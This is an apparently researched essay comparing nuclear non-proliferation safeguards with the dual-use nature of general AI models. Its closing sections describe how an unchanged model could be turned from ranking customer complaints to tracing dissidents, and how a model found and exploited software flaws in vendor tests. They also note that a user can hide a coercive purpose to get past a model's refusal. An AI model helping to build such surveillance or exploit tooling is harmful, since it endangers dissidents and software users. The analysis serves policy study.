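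For a routine visit, the IAEA normally gives a week's notice, or 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It may make some visits unannounced. States can try to deceive inspectors by replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another site for the day, so inspectors sometimes visit two sites at once. At centrifuge plants declared to enrich no further than 5 per cent, inspectors can enter the machine halls at short notice and wipe surfaces with clean cloths to look for traces of more highly enriched uranium. The procedure limits what they learn about the centrifuges, which are commercial and military secrets.

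IAEA staff combine these findings with satellite pictures, trade records and information from other governments to draw a conclusion about each state every year. The Director General reports the conclusions to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, and Rost points out that any of the Council's five veto holders can protect an ally. Safeguards are therefore better at warning of violations than at stopping them. The IAEA describes their purpose similarly, as deterring states through the risk of early detection.

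### Eighty kilograms of doubt

Accounts of nuclear material are weakest at large reprocessing plants. Japan has spent decades building one at Rokkasho, originally due in 1997. Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002) put its possible output at 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. SRS Watch (2023), another campaign group, cites a lower figure of 6.6 tonnes from Japan's electricity companies.

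Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and the uncertainty in its annual balance is 1 per cent, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors set their alarm to go off by mistake in 1 per cent of balances, a state that took 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 1.3 per cent. The state would have to take about 186 kilograms, enough for 23 bombs by the IAEA's yardstick, before the chance reached 50 per cent.

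CNIC, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, says in *Data*, its set of figures on Japan's plutonium, that such mismatches are inevitable at plants that process large amounts of material. The IAEA agrees that this kind of diversion is hard to detect from the accounts when throughput is very large.

Balancing the material accounts every month makes a large, sudden removal much easier to detect, because 1 per cent of a month's throughput is just under 7 kilograms. Slow removal remains difficult to detect, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction each month, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

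Inspectors therefore try to monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave. They check the pipework against the design during construction, before concrete and radiation make it inaccessible. Once the plant is running, instruments track the solutions in its tanks, radiation detectors register plutonium passing through doorways, and cameras and seals cover the stores. The legal limits on inspection allow for this extra work. A power reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plutonium plant, the limit is 30 times the square root of its stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. At 8 tonnes, the limit is almost 2,700 person-days, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock.

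Greenpeace argued that deficient safeguards would allow someone to remove enough plutonium for several bombs a year from Rokkasho. Its criticism of the plutonium accounts had merit. Whether surveillance makes up for their weaknesses is a matter of judgement, because the uncertainty of camera surveillance can't be expressed in kilograms. An operator could also disguise stolen plutonium as measured waste if nobody checked the waste independently. Every safeguard except the original measurements depends on the government continuing to let inspectors and their equipment stay.

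### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked that declared material was where it should be. Iraq had joined the treaty, declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha near Baghdad and passed its inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly by electromagnetic separation. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

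Better accounts would not have exposed this programme, because they covered only what Iraq had declared. In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It found that existing agreements already allowed some measures, such as taking environmental samples at places its inspectors visited. Others needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model text for an Additional Protocol that states could sign. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards.

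A state with a protocol must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies in this information, such as a factory making centrifuge parts in a country with no declared enrichment plant. In 2004, for example, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without telling the IAEA.

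Inspectors under the protocol normally give at least 24 hours' notice, although two hours can be enough for another building on a site they are already visiting, so journalists are only partly right when they describe these as snap inspections. Inspectors are not allowed to check every declaration systematically, and they need a specific reason to go beyond the places a state has listed, such as taking samples to settle an inconsistency. The state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect secrets, provided that inspectors can still establish whether undeclared work is going on.

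For a state with a protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. It first did so in 1999. A state that receives this conclusion may get fewer routine inspections, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Adopting a protocol is still voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline. The IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

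### What suppliers will sell

Export rules act earlier than inspections, by preventing states from obtaining equipment they could misuse, such as enrichment plants. After India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 member governments now agree on common guidelines and apply them through their own export laws. One list covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a second list for dual-use goods, such as strong steels and precision machine tools.

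Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally sold items on its trigger list only to states without nuclear weapons that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, though the group made an exception for India in 2008. Stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing, agreed in 2011, say a buyer should have an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, an alternative arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. Sellers of enrichment plants are also supposed to supply them in a form that does not let the buyer copy the technology. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they cannot stop a state from developing its own centrifuges or buying them on the black market.

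The United States adds its own conditions through "123 agreements", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American companies can export reactors or fuel only to countries that have one. The United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement. Non-proliferation experts call this the "gold standard", according to i24NEWS's *Trump approves deal with Saudi Arabia allowing them to enrich uranium*. Most other 123 agreements contain no such ban, but they require American consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses material obtained under them.

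A country that gives up enrichment depends on foreign fuel, and a supplier could cut it off for political reasons. Fuel guarantees are meant to remove this reason for building a national enrichment plant. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly one full load for a large reactor, which it can sell to a member whose supply fails for reasons unrelated to the market. Russia holds a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. No state is known to have drawn on either. The reserves may have reassured some governments, but they don't address the motives of a government that wants enrichment for prestige, for industrial reasons or as a route to a bomb.

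### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The United States has recently become more willing to accept enrichment by its partners. On 22 July 2026 it signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not rule out enrichment or reprocessing. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that the agreement omits the Additional Protocol, which the Biden administration's version would have included.

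According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), Saudi Arabia's permission to enrich uranium depends on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable. A separate agreement provides for bilateral safeguards, but only at installations covered by the deal. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards still apply to all of the kingdom's declared material. Inspectors would lack the wider access granted by the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced because ordinary safeguards had missed Iraq's undeclared work.

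In AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies criticised the deal as "a revolutionary new approach" to non-proliferation. Critics also point to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's statement in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, insists that the agreement meets the highest non-proliferation standards. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead, and American involvement would give Washington at least some influence over the programme. This argument for the deal is stronger for reactors than for centrifuges, because China and Russia also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and have accepted its restrictions on enrichment technology.

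Congress can stop the agreement only by passing a resolution against it, with two-thirds majorities if the president vetoes it. In early December 2026, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, although the incoming Democratic Congress could still obstruct it through legislation, oversight and the budget. President Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text does not require this. The deal could also affect the gold standard, because the Emirati agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones.

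South Korea has a stronger civilian case, with a large fleet of reactors, no enrichment plant of its own and storage pools that are filling with spent fuel. It also has an Additional Protocol in force. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows it to enrich material covered by the agreement only with American consent, and only to below 20 per cent. In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. The statement did not itself give consent, and it left the scope and timing to further talks.

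Opinion polls regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, so some American experts worry that an enrichment plant would bring it closer to being able to build them. The United States has approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea could lawfully take the submarines' fuel out of routine safeguards, and the IAEA would then have to negotiate a special arrangement to keep track of it.

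## Where the nuclear separation has held and where it has failed

South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, but today it runs a large fleet of power reactors and has no nuclear weapons. Political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to find out whether civilian nuclear programmes usually lead towards weapons or away from them. They disagree, largely because they have measured different things.

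### Cooperation agreements and power reactors

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one state offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. One explanation is that a government that already has nuclear engineers and equipment can expect to build a bomb more cheaply, so it may try in response to a smaller threat.

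For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, recorded whether a power reactor was running or under construction, and whether the country began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. Pursuit meant a serious step, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology used only for weapons. He also compared how weapons programmes fared in countries with and without a civilian nuclear energy programme at the time.

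| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons, counting only running reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
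| Years of pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions because so few countries have tried to build a bomb. About 15 weapons programmes began in the whole period, judging by the percentages. One was in a country with a running power reactor, and about three were in countries still building their first. A single doubtful case can therefore change the result. Iran, for example, had stopped work on its reactor at Bushehr when it began its weapons programme, and if Miller leaves Iran out, the apparent link in the second row is no longer close to statistical significance.

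Rich industrial countries are also better able to build power stations and bombs. Miller ran nine statistical models, some of which allowed for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. Energy programmes had no statistically significant effect in any of them, and the estimated effect was negative in seven. But when he used his broadest measure and allowed for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had an estimated 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He concedes that the models are limited in what they can detect because such events are rare. The results are evidence against a strong effect of power reactors, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

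Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point. Where the agreement came first, such a country supports Fuhrmann's finding because it had been promised civilian help, and Miller's because it pursued the bomb without an energy programme. General nuclear knowledge may make weapons more likely, while a working power industry gives a government more to lose by pursuing them.

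Neither Fuhrmann nor Miller could assign reactors to countries at random. A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason, which would exaggerate the effect Fuhrmann found. A government that invests in power stations may care more about trade than weapons, which would make power programmes look safer than they are. Miller found little evidence that countries with energy programmes were generally easier to pressure, although they were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies and so had less need for a bomb of their own.

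### Why dependence on suppliers holds governments back

Miller argues that a civilian programme attracts attention and creates dependence. Foreign contracts and visible reactors give intelligence agencies something to watch. His evidence on this is 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes. Analysts underestimated weapons programmes less often when the country also had an energy programme, but they overestimated them more often, so they were no more accurate overall. Governments choose which assessments to declassify, so the sample may be skewed.

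A state that avoids power reactors may escape this attention. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret, and was probably only a few years from producing a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme.

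Dependence on suppliers restrained Sweden, which had planned from the late 1940s to generate power and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. Its reactors used heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The heavy water came from the United States, and using the reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963, Swedish officials had concluded that reactors cooled by ordinary water would be cheaper, but these needed enriched American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States kept the price of this fuel low partly to encourage countries to choose these reactors.

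Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes and began building power reactors soon afterwards. When the United States pressured Taiwan in 1977, most officials at one meeting argued for giving in. They expected nuclear power to supply half the island's electricity, and the Americans controlled the fuel. Canada told South Korea that it would get no power reactors unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although they also feared losing American military protection.

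This leverage works only if suppliers use it. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other foreign policy aims mattered more. South African leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb.

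American leverage has also declined. In 2017, only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were export sales by US companies. Miller advises Washington not to demand the "gold standard" ban on enrichment and reprocessing, because buyers can go to Russia instead. He would rely on quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. This argument supports the Saudi agreement, but it assumes that a later administration would be willing to carry out the threat.

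The developer of a closed AI model has similar leverage over customers who depend on it, while the developer of an open-weight model has none.

### States that stop short of a bomb

A count of states with nuclear weapons leaves out those that could build one quickly. Miller cites a dataset by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach in which 21 countries, 15 of them with nuclear energy programmes, developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons. Some research suggests that this latent capability gives states more bargaining power and helps deter attack, so a government can gain some of the political value of a bomb from plants it describes as civilian.

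A country can also be left with latency after outsiders help to stop its weapons programme. Vipin Narang, whose work Miller cites, argues that some governments keep the option open because building a bomb would bring sanctions and might lead rivals to build their own. Miller suggests that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden would arguably have acquired weapons without timely intelligence and American pressure. On this view the separation succeeded in all five, since none had a bomb when Miller wrote in 2017. But their restraint depended on threats and incentives that could change, and the technical obstacles to building a bomb had become smaller.

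### India's research reactor

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, shows that a promise of peaceful use offers little protection when the parties have not agreed what it means. Canada supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The Canadian agreement dated from 1956, the year before the IAEA was founded, and did not provide for international inspection of the reactor.

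CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India did not need to import enriched fuel for it. Indian engineers built a plant near Bombay to reprocess the spent fuel, and in May 1974 they exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada rejected this interpretation and later ended nuclear cooperation.

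India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on "peaceful" explosions did not bind it. Because the reactor produced no electricity, the case fits Fuhrmann's warning about apparently harmless assistance better than the fear that power stations lead to bombs. However, Miller notes that India used its energy programme to justify the fuel-cycle plants that later supplied its weapons.

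### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement only took effect in 1992. By then the country had secretly built a reactor suited to making plutonium. American intelligence had noticed the construction in 1982, about two years after it began, and took two more years to recognise what the reactor could do. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to North Korea's reactors.

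Analysis from the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea indicated that the country had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs, far more than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, the government refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for the promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. Construction of the first reactor began in 2002 and stopped the following year, after the agreement had broken down.

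North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It claimed that only one day of the required three months' notice remained, because it had served the rest ten years earlier. North Korea extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been stored under IAEA seal, and it tested its first weapon in 2006.

Inspectors had detected the violation more than a decade before the test, but they had no power to remove the plutonium. The treaty also does not require a country that withdraws to give up material or plants it acquired as a member.

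### Iran from 3.67 to 60 per cent

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power station fuel. It also accepted a low cap on its stockpile and more inspections, including those under the Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. The negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

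The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits a year later, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so Iran could stockpile uranium at this level while inspectors measured it. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

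By then the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The number of significant quantities, the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb, follows from the uranium-235 content:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran would first have to enrich it further, but only about 2 per cent of the separative work remains, and a small undeclared centrifuge plant could finish it.

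Iran says it has never sought nuclear weapons. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026), the government says it needs the enriched material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. The United States does use highly enriched naval fuel, but Iran has no nuclear-powered vessel, so the explanation hardly accounts for a stock of this size.

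### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

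The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports. This reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but the strikes also ended the monitoring that had let outsiders know where the uranium was. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation a few days later.

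Several attempts to restore inspection failed. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the IAEA report of 13 November 2026, describes them. In September 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for bringing inspectors back. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution demanding information. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA asked for access but did not get it.

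The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a longer war. On 17 June, Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained. The legal ground was still the unexplained uranium traces, a dispute older than the war (Arab News, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over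 nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

In the November report, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. He was not accusing Iran of diverting it. The IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant contained any nuclear material.

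On 18 November, Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Under the IAEA's old detection goals, inspectors aimed to discover a diversion of such material within a month. Other evidence is somewhat reassuring. Grossi had said in October that there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reported that in June he had described a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still where it had been before the strikes, though an impression is much weaker evidence than a sealed container that an inspector has measured.

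### Iran's objection to inspection under attack

Iran argues that it has not suspended its safeguards obligations but cannot carry them out because of the attacks. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the UN in Vienna, said air strikes had made safe access for inspectors "materially impossible". In The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused Iran's opponents of attacking safeguarded facilities, disrupting inspection and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. In mid-November he said inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

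Inspections might also reveal information that is useful to attackers. The United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said this could encourage inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but Iran still has reason to fear that an exact account of where its uranium is could help someone choose the next target. According to the editor's introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many nuclear programmes attacked in the past were also under IAEA safeguards. If governments come to believe that inspection makes an attack more likely, fewer of them will accept more inspection than they have to.

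The objection is strongest for the bombed sites, since the IAEA itself withdrew its staff for safety reasons and has called the situation unprecedented. But it does not justify refusing all inspections, because inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September and October 2026, when Iran was under the same threats. Grossi says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He has offered to take Iran's safety and security concerns into account and to restore inspections step by step.

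Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026). The separation still works there, with imported low-enriched fuel that inspectors can check. It has lapsed for Iran's enriched stockpile. The physical difference between reactor fuel and bomb material has not changed since 2015, but the agreement on enrichment limits is gone, and so is the access that let inspectors check where the uranium was.

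Such a lapse is unusual among countries with nuclear power. Miller counted 31 with operating programmes in 2017, of which seven had nuclear weapons. Of the other 24, 18 had never pursued them by his definition. South Africa had built a small arsenal and dismantled it, while Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan had abandoned their weapons programmes. Iran, the remaining country, was then still keeping to the 2015 limits.

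## Why one AI model can do both civilian and coercive work

Even Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium needs further enrichment to reach the level that weapon designers prefer. A general-purpose AI model needs no comparable processing. A police force can use the same model that a firm uses for its correspondence to search people's private messages, without changing the model's weights.

### What training leaves open

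During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in all kinds of documents. Skills that help with many kinds of document reduce its errors most. For example, working out whom "she" refers to improves predictions in novels, court judgments and hospital records. So does translating a phrase or seeing which step of a plan has to come first. Fine-tuning the model to do what users ask then lets people apply these skills to almost any task they can describe.

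What the model then does depends on four things people supply when they run it. The instruction states the task, and the data are the documents, records or pictures to work on. Tools are other programs the model can call, such as a database search or an email account. Permissions determine what those programs may do without a person's approval. The model only produces output, but some of that output is commands, which the surrounding software carries out before returning the results to the model. Developers call a model an agent when it works through a task this way, choosing each command based on the last result.

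Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so one copy can at the same time sort invoices for one customer and informers' reports for another.

A coercive user may still want to fine-tune the model, perhaps on the slang or dialect in which a banned movement writes. This is the closest equivalent to enriching uranium beyond reactor grade for use in weapons. But fine-tuning is often unnecessary, and a bank with customers in the same region might fine-tune the model in the same way.

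### Customer complaints and dissidents

Suppose a telephone company wants to find the most urgent complaints it receives. A model reads each message and extracts the names, phone numbers, places and dates. It merges records that seem to concern the same person, such as "A. Kovacs" and "Anna Kovacs" at one address. It links people who mention the same thing, since three neighbours with a dead line probably share one fault. Finally, it scores each case as the company has instructed, with lost emergency calls counting most, and puts the highest-scoring cases at the top of a queue.

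A security service could run intercepted messages through the same system. Three neighbours who mention the same square and the same evening would then look like they were planning a protest. The service would rewrite the scoring instruction to give the most weight to organising others, followed by contact with a known activist.

| Part of the system | Customer complaints | Tracing dissidents | Does it change? |
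|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A general-purpose model | The same model | No |
| Linking software | Matches names, numbers and places | The same software | No |
| Instruction | Rank by urgency | Rank by role in organising protest | Yes, by a few sentences |
| Data | Messages that customers sent to the company | Intercepted messages, call records, informers' reports | Yes |
| Tools | Customer accounts, refund system | Identity register, location records | Yes |
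| Permissions | Offer a refund up to a fixed sum | Add a name to a watch list | Yes |
| People who act on the result | Engineers and refund staff | Police officers | Yes |

Models save a similar amount of labour in both cases. They process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reading a million messages of 200 tokens each and writing a 40-token summary of each would take 200 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. Anthropic, an AI company, priced its Claude Mythos Preview model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $10,000. A person spending a minute on each message would take almost 17,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Much cheaper models can also read and summarise messages.

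Errors have different consequences in civilian and coercive uses, however. In a city of a million people with 1,000 protest organisers, a system that finds 90 per cent of the organisers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would produce 900 correct names and 9,990 wrong ones. Only about one in twelve people on its list would be an organiser. A telephone company with a list this poor would waste some engineers' time. A police force that has to justify each arrest to a judge could do little with it. One that answers to no court could question everybody on it, so weak legal limits make a mediocre model more useful for repression.

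People have already tried to build something like the second system. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media. They used ChatGPT for ordinary programming and marketing tasks, such as debugging code and writing sales material. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not verify this. The tool itself seemed to run on other models, including an open-weight one from Meta.

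A developer can train its model to refuse to help target dissidents, but a user can leave out the purpose and ask only for help matching names and ranking messages.

### Conversion time

The IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material range from a week to a year, assuming everything else is ready. If the data, tools and officers are likewise in place, converting the complaints system requires only rewriting its instruction and connecting it to another database, which could take an afternoon.

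An inspector would have almost no chance of catching the switch from civilian to coercive work as it happened. A copy of the weights would not help, since the weights would be identical before and after. The instructions, the connected databases and the records of what the system did would show the difference, but the user controls all of these when it runs the model on its own machines.

Assembling the rest of a surveillance system can take much longer. A ministry that wants to join call records to an identity register may need new laws, contracts with telephone companies and years of work on incompatible files. Outsiders might notice this work, as they might notice the construction of an enrichment plant. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts fission's need for rare materials and complex infrastructure with how cheaply models spread once their weights are public.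 That contrast is fair for the model itself, but a surveillance state also needs infrastructure, such as linked records.

In cyber attack, the model can do much of the conversion work itself. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported research by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed software flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. This leaves defenders less time to patch a flaw after it becomes public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

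### Cyber attack as a by-product of coding skill

Computer security also offers the best evidence that coercive ability comes with general ability. An attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and then an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never allowed). When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits that it gave access only to selected organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this, and call the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) likewise attributes it to the model's coding and reasoning skills.

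The tests used little more than an ordinary programming product. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses and wrote a report with a demonstration of any flaw it found. To save effort, the researchers first had it rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

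A report that describes a flaw in a program is as useful to someone who wants to break into the program as to someone who wants to repair it. Attack and repair also involve some of the same work. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to know what triggers it, and a security team may write an exploit to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits.

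An AI model can be good at fixing software flaws but poor at exploiting them, though this gap may not last. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". It had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on ExploitGym, a test led by university researchers. Given two hours for each of 898 known flaws, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 as intended and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Anyone who had relied on Opus 4.6 being poor at exploiting flaws would have lost that protection with the next advance in general ability.

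Anthropic is describing its own product here, and when it made the announcement, most of the flaws it had found were still secret because they had not been fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore gathered the public evidence. On its index of about fifteen security tests, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. The index mostly measures how well models write exploits. Epoch AI was less sure of a leap in the ability to find flaws, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. In the heavily audited program curl, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

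Whether the skill came from general training is harder to check from outside. The phrase "did not explicitly train" does not rule out a great deal of writing about hacking in the pre-training data. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some indirect support. It estimates the length of the longest tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. For security tasks, this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The equivalent figure for general software tasks, based on data from the research organisation METR, was 4.2 months. One would expect similar rates if both kinds of task depended on the same skills. The similarity does not prove that they do, because developers could have been improving the two separately, and AISI had only six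 security tasks of eight hours or more.

Models from more than one company show this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

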